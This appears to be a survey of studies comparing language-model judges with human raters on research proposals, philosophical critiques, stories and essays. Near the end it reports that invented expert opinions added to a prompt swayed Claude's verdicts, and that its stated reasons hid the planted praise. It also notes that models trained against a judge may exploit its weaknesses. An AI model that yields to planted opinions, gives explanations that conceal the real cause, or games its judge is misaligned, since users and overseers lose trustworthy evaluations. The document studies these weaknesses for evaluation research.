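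This seems to have made the models much less accurate. With the question visible, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on pairs from different questions and 31% on pairs from the same question. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 50% on same-question pairs.

Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by 17 points on average, but only to about 47%. So hiding it removed a source of error, but the models still did no better than guessing. There are only 18 such pairs, and all the models judged the same ones, so a few odd labels could lower every model's accuracy.

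A judge that chose proposals by how well they answered the question would score about 50% if that had nothing to do with quality. Scores near 30% suggest that the researchers tended to prefer the proposal that answered less directly. One of them complained that a proposal was "just executing the prompt". The experts in the RQ-Bench study similarly disliked GPT-5.5's questions for staying too close to the papers that prompted them. An obvious response to a question is often the most direct one, so a judge that rewards directness may mark down originality.

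### Novelty scores that models didn't use

Baig and colleagues also had five models score which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable (easier to complete) and more novel. They correlated these scores with the model's own choices and with the researchers' labels:

| Quality | Correlation with the model's choice | Correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
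| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models chose the proposals they considered important, but judging by importance hardly helped them predict the labels. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models had scored as more novel, but the models' own choices were only weakly related to those scores. The paper calls this a novelty bias, which here means that the models gave novelty too little weight.

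These correlations suggest that always choosing the proposal with the higher novelty score could match more of the labels than Fable 5's 60%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this rule would match about 65% of the labels at a correlation of 0.36 and 72% at 0.51. Because the rule comes from looking at these same 92 labels, it would need testing on new pairs.

The judges in the RQ-Bench study similarly failed to notice when questions were narrow unless asked directly. Models may give more useful judgments when they are asked about one quality at a time, and people decide how much each quality counts, than when they are asked which proposal is better.

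### What the filter removed

The researchers rated only proposals that had passed Opus 4.6's filter. This could make the benchmark unfairly hard for models, because the filter may have already removed the proposals whose faults a model can detect.

Suppose, for example, that Opus 4.6's ratings correlate at 0.5 with a researcher's across all the proposals it wrote. It would then put 67% of random pairs in the same order as the researcher. If the filter kept the 3 proposals out of 80 that Opus 4.6 rated highest, its ratings of those proposals would vary much less. The correlation would fall to about 0.2, and Opus 4.6 would put about 56% of pairs in the same order as the researcher.

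The actual filter was probably milder, because only the first round selected directly on Opus 4.6's opinion of a proposal's quality. Keeping the best of four would lower the share from 67% to 62%. The two-point minimum gap then favours the models, because it keeps the pairs that a researcher rated furthest apart.

The models' scores don't fit the idea that filtering is the main problem. Filtering should lower the accuracy of Claude models most, since they probably rate proposals somewhat like Opus 4.6 does, yet the nine Claude models averaged 53% and the ten others 51%. And if Opus 4.6's ratings were useful, filtering on them would pull its accuracy down toward 50%, but it scored 29% on the 52 less repetitive pairs.

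It's also unclear whether the filter selected for quality at all. In a separate comparison between proposals from the full pipeline and ones Opus 4.6 wrote without it, researchers preferred the pipeline's proposals only about half the time. But the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so they could have missed a real improvement.

To settle this, researchers could rate a random sample of the rejected proposals under the same procedure, with discussion and confidence labels. If models ordered that sample much better than they ordered the 135 proposals that passed the filter, the results on those 135 would understate the models' ability.

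## Critiques of philosophical arguments

Philosophers who disagree about free will can often agree that a particular objection is a good one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) relies on this kind of agreement. It introduces LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a collection of objections to arguments, with expert ratings of each objection. A judge does well on LMCA if it rates the objections as the experts did.

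LMCA covers conceptual questions. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can make progress by weighing arguments. For example, nobody can check whether utilitarianism (the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being) is true. But suppose Alice defends utilitarianism only for actions that affect finitely many people, and Bob objects that it fails when an action could affect infinitely many. Even someone who rejects utilitarianism could see that Bob's objection doesn't address Alice's claim.

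### What the experts score

Each item in LMCA consists of a position, which is usually a short argument, and a critique of it. The experts score the critique from 0 to 1 on six qualities:

- Centrality is how much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
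- Clarity is how precisely a reader can work out what the critique means after some effort. A dense but rigorous proof can score 1.
- Dead weight is the share of the critique that contributes nothing, such as a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any.
- Single issue is whether the critique keeps to one objection. This describes the critique and doesn't measure its quality.

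Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who had fully accepted the position should lose a quarter of their confidence in it.

The product of centrality and strength is also more reliable than either score alone, because experts can divide the same judgement differently between the two. Suppose a position recommends approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. A critique shows that approval voting fails some criterion and argues that the criterion is essential, when it hardly matters. One expert thinks the critique attacks the claim that approval voting meets every essential criterion, and gives it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another thinks it attacks only the claim that approval voting meets this criterion, and gives it a centrality of 0.1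 and a strength of 1. They agree about how much damage the critique does, and both products are 0.1. Cooper and colleagues therefore never compare raters or models on centrality or strength alone.

The product of centrality and strength also stays the same when a critic adds a bad objection to a good one. Suppose claim X has a centrality of 0.4, and X and Y together have a centrality of 0.8. A critique that refutes X has a strength of 1, so the product is 0.4. If the critic also attacks Y and fails, centrality rises to 0.8 and strength falls to 0.5, so the product is still 0.4. The failed attack lowers the correctness score instead.

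Experts also give each critique an overall score. They start from the product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. Insight and good writing might raise a score from 0.5 to 0.6. A complete refutation might get only 0.5 if the critique is muddled and full of errors.

Insight therefore has a small direct effect on the overall score, but another rule makes the score reflect insight more closely. A point scores 0 for strength if anyone who might write the position would already know it. For example, if a position recommends a policy because of one advantage, the reply that policies can have disadvantages scores 0 unless it names a disadvantage. The judges that praised obvious assumptions in hand surgery papers failed to make this kind of distinction. Novelty doesn't affect the experts' scores, so a famous old objection can score 1.

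### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Philosophers have long debated whether a conclusion about what someone ought to do can follow from purely factual premises. One position in LMCA claims to show that it can:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations, just as someone can believe in ghosts even if there are none.

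In a better critique, the problem is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 and called it insightful. In its reasoning, it identified the first premise as a description of a belief, which is why the critique fails, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Objecting that a premise hides an "ought" is a standard reply to arguments of this kind, but the critique directs that objection at the wrong premise. Opus 4 seems to have recognised the standard reply without checking whether it applied.

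This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on LMCA, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. Showing the model examples led it to reason more carefully and avoid some of these mistakes.

### Weighting each mistake

Ordinary pairwise ranking error counts every reversed pair equally. If an expert scores two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, though, a judge that reverses them may not have made a mistake at all. Cooper and colleagues therefore weight each reversal by the difference between the expert's scores:

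error for one position = (sum of the expert's score differences on reversed pairs) / (number of pairs)

If the judge gives two critiques the same score, half the difference counts. The final figure is the average over all positions. For example, suppose a position has three critiques:

| Critique | Expert's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 |

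The judge reverses A and B, which adds 0.4 to the total penalty. It ties A and C, which adds half of 0.6, or 0.3. It orders B and C correctly, which adds nothing. The weighted error is 0.7 / 3 = 0.23, while the unweighted error would be 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

Even bad judges have small weighted errors. On the version of LMCA in the 2025 paper, random guessing had a weighted error of 0.173. A judge that gave every critique the same score would do about as badly on weighted error, but much better on average squared error. By that second measure, only a few of the leading models of 2025 did better than giving every critique the average expert score, which was a little over 0.3.

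GPT-5 had the lowest weighted error in the paper, at 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Opus 4 and 0.146 for GPT-4o. All three are now old, but among the models tested, newer and larger ones generally did better. Extra reasoning made little difference. Of ten models tested with and without it, six did slightly better with it, three did worse and one did the same.

### One main rater

The 2025 version of LMCA contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The positions come mostly from books, magazines, blogs and philosophy coursework, and cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

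Emery Cooper rated 946 of the original 951 critiques and all but 16 of the later 1,461. A model's result on LMCA therefore largely measures how well it agrees with Cooper, so it matters how well other experts agree with Cooper too.

Three colleagues rated some of the same critiques independently. Cooper and colleagues compared the ratings with a second measure, which averages the errors on the separate scores and gives half the weight to the overall score:

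| Colleague | Critiques | Colleague's error against Cooper | GPT-5's error against Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was. Cautious scoring can produce a small average error, as the constant judge shows, so a ranking measure is better evidence. Four to six people separately rated 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them and revising their ratings. Against the average of the revised ratings, the people's first ratings had weighted ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.068. This comparison favours the people, because each person's own revised ratings are part of the average. The margin of error on GPT-5's result (±0.07) is also as large as the result.

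The raters still agreed with each other far more than the researchers in the TASTE study did. One likely reason is that LMCA's critiques range from worthless to decisive, while the TASTE proposals had all passed a filter. Another is that most of LMCA's raters worked on the dataset together, using a detailed guide to what each score means. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

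Discussion resolved most, but not all, of the large disagreements. One position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. According to a critique of this position, neither someone born without legs nor someone whose government removed their legs at birth is free to walk. Four raters scored the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, depending largely on how convincing they found the comparison.

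In another example, the position is that the state should relocate households to make every district ethnically mixed, and the critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken that right into account. Insightfulness depends on what the reader already knows, so experts who disagree about that can score the same critique very differently.

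Disagreement about the conclusion was less of a problem. Raters who held opposite views on whether one critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on the critique's strength. This supports the idea behind LMCA, though it is only one case.

The labels are also not fully independent of the models. Cooper reviewed the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest LLM judges and could revise them. This probably corrected some mistakes, but it could also have moved the labels slightly toward the models' ratings.

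### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 12, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA has 60% of the weight. ACCoRD has 20% and measures whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, has the other 20%. A score of 0 on the index corresponds to random guessing, and 100 to a perfect result on every test.

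Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% interval ±2.1). Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the noise in human ratings would limit even an ideal judge to about 85 on LMCA:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Opus 5's 73.6 combines its LMCA score, weighted at 60%, with its scores on ACCoRD and DTBench, the latter of which is nearly solved (Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly). Perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56 on LMCA. It probably scored higher, since even the best models are well below the ceiling on ACCoRD.

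The LMCA score in the index is a correlation multiplied by 100. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, the correlation is between a model's overall scores and the average of the experts' overall scores. If most labels come from one person, a ceiling of 0.85 would mean, by the square-root rule, that two experts correlate at about 0.72. The conference reviews in Bao and colleagues' study implied a correlation of only about 0.34. LMCA therefore leaves much more room for a good judge to score above a mediocre one.

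As in Landesberg's experiment, a judge can also score higher on a correlation across all positions by detecting which positions attract better critiques. The weighted ranking error avoids this by comparing only critiques of the same position.

Neither measure stops a judge from using clues about who wrote a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong. A judge could therefore score well by recognising the researchers' style.

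Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. Their published comparison covers models they had evaluated by August 10, 2026, so newer models may already score higher than Opus 5.

### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, by the team behind LMCA, uses LMCA's ratings to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate a critique without writing out any reasoning. Training a model to reason like an expert would require examples of expert reasoning, which take much longer to produce than ratings.

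The judge reads a position and a critique and has to answer with one digit from 0 to 9. The critique's score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge gives 70% to an 8 and 30% to a 3, the score is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. The same critique therefore always gets the same score, whereas the score can change between runs when a model writes out its reasoning first.

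Training on this average alone could go wrong. If the expert's rating were in the middle of the scale, the judge could match it by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The team instead trained the judge to match a bell curve centred on the expert's rating:

target for digit k ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / (2w²))

loss = −sum over the digits of (target for k) × ln(judge's probability for k)

Here y is the expert's rating converted to the 0–9 scale, and w is the width of the curve. The loss penalizes a judge much less for being off by one digit than for being off by six, which suits ratings that are themselves uncertain.

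The team split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split. Every judge ranked its test critiques better than the untrained model did. On average, training closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned before answering and scored each critique three times.

These judges saw their training data three times. On one of the five divisions, the team tried twelve passes, with a smaller training set of 262 critiques:

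| Weighted ranking error | English | Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The error on new critiques kept falling over the twelve passes, even though so much repetition can lead a model to memorise its training data. The trained judge may come close to Opus 4.8 with reasoning, which scored 0.050, but that score comes from a small test on different critiques. The twelve-pass result still needs to be repeated on the other four divisions.

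A few hundred ratings are too few to teach a model much philosophy. The team concludes that the untrained model already had much of the ability it needed and that training drew it out. Training also taught the judge one expert's standards, since most of LMCA's ratings come from Cooper.

### Worthless critiques with high scores

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

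| Author of the critique | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Untrained judge scored at least 0.9 | Trained judge scored at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The trained judge must have become better at telling good critiques from bad ones, because its ranking error fell as well. The fall to 0% could be explained by the judge scoring everything lower, but lowering every score equally wouldn't change the order of the critiques.

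The difference between 29% (about 17 critiques) and 10% (about 4) suggests that the untrained judge was more likely to overrate model-written critiques. If it were equally likely to overrate both kinds, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. On average, though, the untrained judge overrated worthless critiques by more than 0.5 points whoever wrote them, and model-written ones by only 0.10 more. Most of its error therefore came from a general failure to recognise bad arguments.

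One possible reason for the extra 0.10 is that model-written critiques sound more fluent and confident. They may also be more predictable to another model, which can raise their scores, as Wataoka and colleagues found with chatbot responses.

The team tested part of this explanation by rewording the critiques. The scores hardly changed, before or after training, and the trained judge kept its advantage. Scores also stayed similar when the critiques were in Mandarin, but they varied more, and after three passes the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five Mandarin test sets.

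These results make it unlikely that the untrained judge was responding to particular phrases, or that the trained judge had only memorised phrases to penalise. But a paraphrase of a fluent, confident critique is usually fluent and confident too, so the untrained judge could still have been rewarding those qualities. The team could test this by polishing the worthless human-written critiques, making the model-written ones clumsier and more hesitant, and checking whether the judge still treated the two groups differently.

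Another possible explanation is how the critiques were selected for LMCA. The researchers had models write many critiques and had their best LLM judges rate them. They then picked from the critiques on which the judges disagreed most and from some that the judges rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. A worthless critique was therefore more likely to enter the dataset if a judge had overrated it. The researchers didn't filter the human-written critiques this way.

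A fairly mild filter could produce the whole difference. Suppose the untrained judge gives at least 0.9 to 10% of all worthless critiques, whoever wrote them, and the filter is four times as likely to keep one of those as any other worthless critique. Among the model-written critiques that remain, the share with high scores would be

(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 31%

which is close to the observed 29%. The team considers the actual effect fairly weak, because the filter used other judges, and a critique that fools them won't necessarily fool Qwen. Both fluency and filtering may have contributed, and the published results can't separate them. Scoring a random sample of the critiques that models wrote before any filtering would show how much the filter matters.

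If filtering does explain the difference, models aren't especially good at writing critiques that fool judges, but the 29% still matters to anyone who uses a judge to choose among machine-written arguments. Keeping the highest-scoring few of a thousand critiques is a much stronger filter than the one used to build LMCA, and it favours the critiques that the judge overrates. The team hopes to use judges like this one to train models to reason better about conceptual questions. They expect a model trained this way to look for weaknesses in the judge, and they have not yet tested how well their judge would withstand this.

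## Stories and essays judged by readers

Readers of a story or an essay respond to the whole piece, usually without a guide, whereas Cooper and colleagues' raters followed a detailed guide and scored one objection at a time. Researchers may record readers' responses as upvotes, a teacher's choice between two scripts or ratings of creativity, and these measure different things.

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of whole stories. It used the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which scores a story's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), the study aimed to test whether ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 assessed stories as experts did. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and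 colleagues, 2026) lists it among the studies that found weaker agreement between models and people.

### Ratings of creativity

A more recent comparison also found weak agreement. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, gathered 200 short stories. Half came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to each other's prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other half. A mixed group of 115 readers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who or what had written them. Llama 3.3 70B, which had written none of the stories, scored the same qualities one at a time. Some of the averages were:

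| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers clearly favoured the AI stories only on authenticity and elaboration. Llama's scores favoured them on all 11 qualities, and its margin on novelty was more than four times the readers'. The two margins on creativity look similar, but Llama's creativity scores had almost no room to differ. It gave every AI story a 5, so those scores can't be used to choose among them.

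On the human stories, Llama's creativity scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.23 with the readers' scores. Tutone and colleagues overstate the failure when they say that Llama's scores "completely failed to correlate" with human judgements. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, so if two readers' scores correlated at 0.3, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the average ratings at only about 0.70. Noise in the ratings is a less convincing explanation for the result on surprise, where tau was 0.01.

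Translation may also have made the two sets of stories seem more alike to readers than the originals were. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose the Italian version read them in a model's wording.

Simple formulas did no better than Llama. The Creativity Index, which measures how few of a text's word sequences already appear on the web, correlated at 0.07 with readers' creativity ratings. Readers gave slightly higher ratings to more predictable stories, so favoring predictable wording isn't unique to models.

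Lyu and colleagues found better agreement on shorter texts. They had 293 people write 1,103 ideas for three tasks, such as saving water. Three trained raters and six models scored each idea's creativity from 1 to 7. The models' average score correlated at 0.50 with the raters' average. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini.

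Lyu and colleagues call this moderate alignment, but another trained rater might not have done much better. The reliability was 0.45 for a single rater and 0.71 for the average of three, so a fourth rater should correlate with that average at about √(0.45 × 0.71) = 0.57.

Several differences could explain why these models did better than Llama. Each model read the ideas in batches of 25, so it could compare them, and did this five times with the ideas in different orders. The raters were trained, and every idea came from a person. The ideas were far simpler than stories, and differences between the three tasks may have raised the correlation.

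*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports much higher agreement on stories. Its judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time, and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. These figures cover labels for quality, genre, tone and style, and aren't corrected for chance. On quality alone, the judge agreed with people slightly less often than people agreed with each other.

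### What training on readers' votes adds

Upvotes provide far more labels than researchers could afford to collect. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories written for the same WritingPrompts prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as better. It uses 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

Older stories have had longer to collect upvotes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was posted later. They also required at least ten upvotes for each story and a clear difference between the two. The longer story had more upvotes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A model trained without this last step strongly preferred the longer story.

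Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best prompted judge, agreeing with the upvotes on 73% of the test pairs. Llama 3.1 8B agreed on 58% when prompted, while a Llama model of the same size trained on the upvotes agreed on 78%. Another version, trained to write out its reasoning before judging, agreed on only 72%.

The advantage mostly disappeared on new machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories each for 40 prompts, and the trained Llama model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the story it picked as best 57% of the time and the one it picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, so Fein and colleagues take the result as evidence that the training carries over to new stories.

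But the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. If the scores are normally distributed, they lie about 4.7 standard deviations apart on the model's scale. When a reader's scores correlate with the model's at r, the reader prefers the model's favourite with probability

Φ(4.7 × r / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. Leaving out the remaining 2%, the crowdworkers chose the favourite 58% of the time, which corresponds to an r of only about 0.06. Stories by the same model for the same prompt probably differ little in quality, which would lower the correlation. Choosing the best of many similar drafts is also a common reason to use a judge, though.

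Reader reviews have also helped models judge longer works. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes NovelCritique, a small model trained on such reviews, which matched human ratings of book-length stories better than GPT-4o did.

### Trained annotators instead of voters

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which uses 11 trained annotators instead of voters. It contains 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, from poems to advertisements. After a filter removed texts with obvious errors, the annotators scored each remaining text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish. The benchmark kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

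Across 14 prompted judges, average accuracy was 53.9%. Two of them had also taken the LitBench test:

| Judge | Reddit upvotes | Trained annotators, English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 57% |

The drop may occur because the trained annotators value different things from Reddit voters, but differences between the texts could also explain it. People wrote most or all of the Reddit stories, while models wrote every text in WritingPreferenceBench, and its filter removed mistakes that would have made some choices easy. Having Reddit users vote on the WritingPreferenceBench pairs would separate these explanations.

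The abstract's figure of 81.8% for generative reward models, which reason before they score, is one model's result on the English pairs. Averaged over both languages, the three generative models reached about 65%, and four ordinary reward models reached 52.7%. The 52.7% is uncertain because the English results for two unrelated models are almost identical in every genre, which looks like a copying error. So training on preferences doesn't reliably beat prompting unless the preferences resemble the ones the judge has to predict.

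*Beyond Correctness* describes the pairs as matched for length, but the match must be loose. The lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones, so the difference in length within a pair must have a standard deviation of at least 1,802 − 593 = 1,209. A judge could therefore still gain or lose accuracy by responding to length.

Newer judges have improved only a little. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 on 526 of these pairs and found an average accuracy of about 58%. When the order within each pair was swapped, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still chose the same position on 62% of pairs, so it was right in exactly one of the two orders for each of them. If it named a winner every time, its overall accuracy of 58.4% implies that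 it was right on 72% of the remaining pairs. Kimi-K2.6 was inconsistent on only 10.6% of pairs, but the same calculation shows that it was right on just 57% of the rest.

### Teachers and examiners

Models have a better record with schoolchildren's writing. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in the first three years of UK secondary school. The assessment used comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces and a program combines the choices into a scale. The AI judges agreed with 83% of 133,983 teacher decisions, about as often as teachers usually agree with each other.

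No More Marking had first asked models to mark each piece separately and found that they made large, baffling errors. In a history trial, agreement was lower, at 77% according to the Research Schools Network. No More Marking sells the service and also decided which side was wrong in the largest disagreements. It attributes all of them to the teachers. In its main example, a teacher seems to have undervalued a good piece in bad handwriting, which the AI had transcribed.

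University essays were harder for models. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology essays from three UK universities. The models put 35 to 63% of essays in the same degree band as the human markers, depending on the university. They gave most essays middling marks and were least accurate on the best and worst. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* also found that models gave weak essays higher marks than human markers did, and strong essays lower marks.

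These percentages aren't comparable with No More Marking's 83%, because a random guess between two pieces is right 50% of the time, while a random guess among several degree bands is usually right less often. Undergraduates who have passed the same entrance requirements also probably differ less from each other than pupils across three school years do.

The Cambridge models gave higher marks to longer essays and essays with more varied vocabulary, and the researchers judged the models oversensitive to both. Nobody padded or shortened the essays to test the effect of length, so the result doesn't show how much of the extra credit the longer essays deserved. The models' marks agreed better with each other than with the human marks, so a second model would be a poor check on the first.

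### Two invented experts

Around January 2025, No More Marking had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make 398 comparisons among 48 stories by ten-year-olds, which teachers had already judged. Reversing the order of the stories changed 23% of its decisions. Opinions about a text can also sway a judge.

The testers then added to the prompt two invented experts who always preferred the story that the teachers had judged weaker. Claude changed 75% of its decisions to match the experts', and its agreement with the teachers fell to 15%.

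No More Marking doesn't state how often Claude agreed with the teachers before the change, but each meaning of "75%" implies a figure. The experts always backed the weaker story, so Claude could switch to their choice only where it had agreed with the teachers. If it changed 75% of all its decisions, the original agreement was 15 + 75 = 90%. If it changed 75% of the decisions that had matched the teachers', the remaining 15% is a quarter of the original agreement, which was therefore 60%. Both calculations assume that no decision changed in the opposite direction. The lower figure seems more plausible, because 90% would be higher than No More Marking's later judges achieved, though they judged different pupils' work.

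No More Marking acknowledges that someone who trusts experts might reasonably change a few close decisions. The trial didn't show teachers the same invented opinions, so we don't know whether Claude was easier to sway than a person. But a judge that changes most of its correct decisions is of little use when a prompt contains someone else's verdict.

Pupils could exploit this without access to the prompt. The testers took one pair of stories and added expert praise to the end of the one Claude had rejected and expert criticism to the end of the other. Claude switched its choice and explained it by the stories' organisation and spelling. It didn't mention the experts, so reading the explanation wouldn't have revealed the trick. No More Marking's later report of 83% agreement doesn't include a repeat of this test, so it's unclear whether newer judges would resist it.

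### Popularity and insight

A story can be popular without being insightful. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. They also note that people upvote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. A judge trained on upvotes learns what amuses that audience, which may have little to do with whether a story teaches readers anything.

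People's creativity ratings can also depend on facts unrelated to the idea. Lyu and colleagues showed 1,195 people and the six models descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions had an extra sentence about the product's social or market context. A sentence about a prestigious brand raised people's creativity ratings by 0.29 points, and one about fashionability raised them by 0.33. The models' ratings barely changed. This counts as disagreement with people, but anyone looking for insight would probably prefer the models' ratings.

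The blogger jonasmoman had Gemini and Claude models score essays for an imaginary writing contest, and found that they rewarded expressive prose and were too impressed by arguments in formal notation. A judge looking for contest winners could therefore mark down an essay whose difficult idea needs plain, dry writing. The findings are one person's informal impressions, with no human scores for comparison.

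Few studies ask readers about insight itself. The quality closest to insight in Tutone and colleagues' survey was value, which covered whether a story was enriching, interesting or emotionally engaging. Fein and colleagues mention insight only in one of the prompts they tried for the judges.

An exception is a set of 180 comparisons in Chen and colleagues' tests, labelled by which of two clinical reviews showed more insight. The judges matched the label 51.6% of the time on average with a plain prompt and 47.6% with a scoring guide. If people called some pairs ties, a judge that always named a winner would score below 50% by guessing. The comparisons come from *MetaSyn* (2026), which found that its automatic insight scores were good enough for comparing whole systems but not individual reviews.

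Chen and colleagues also describe how a judge can reward a report for broad coverage even when it barely answers the question. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly general software instructions, and dealt with the orientation problem in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

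## Studies in which the model agrees with experts

Four studies from 2026 report that a model judged scientific work about as well as an expert did, or nearly as well. The strongest result is in *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a database that condenses 256,227 AI papers into short statements of findings and unsolved problems. Language models use this database to propose research ideas. To check their model judges, Liu and colleagues had three experts score 72 ideas without knowing which of six systems had produced each one. Each system used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to generate one idea for each of 12 topics.

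The experts scored six qualities. One was what the paper calls novelty, meaning whether an idea offers an inspiring new perspective, which is close to insight. Another was literature novelty, meaning what the idea's mechanism adds to earlier papers. Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 and with Astra's at 0.59. Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, meaning whether the argument holds together. Weaker judges' scores correlated less with the experts', and the lowest correlation was 0.43, for Qwen3.8-27B.

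In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of research reports. Their system looks for ideas that fit the existing literature but that no current group of researchers is likely to propose. An automated pipeline then runs experiments on the ideas and writes the reports that GPT-5.5 compares. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people per pair.

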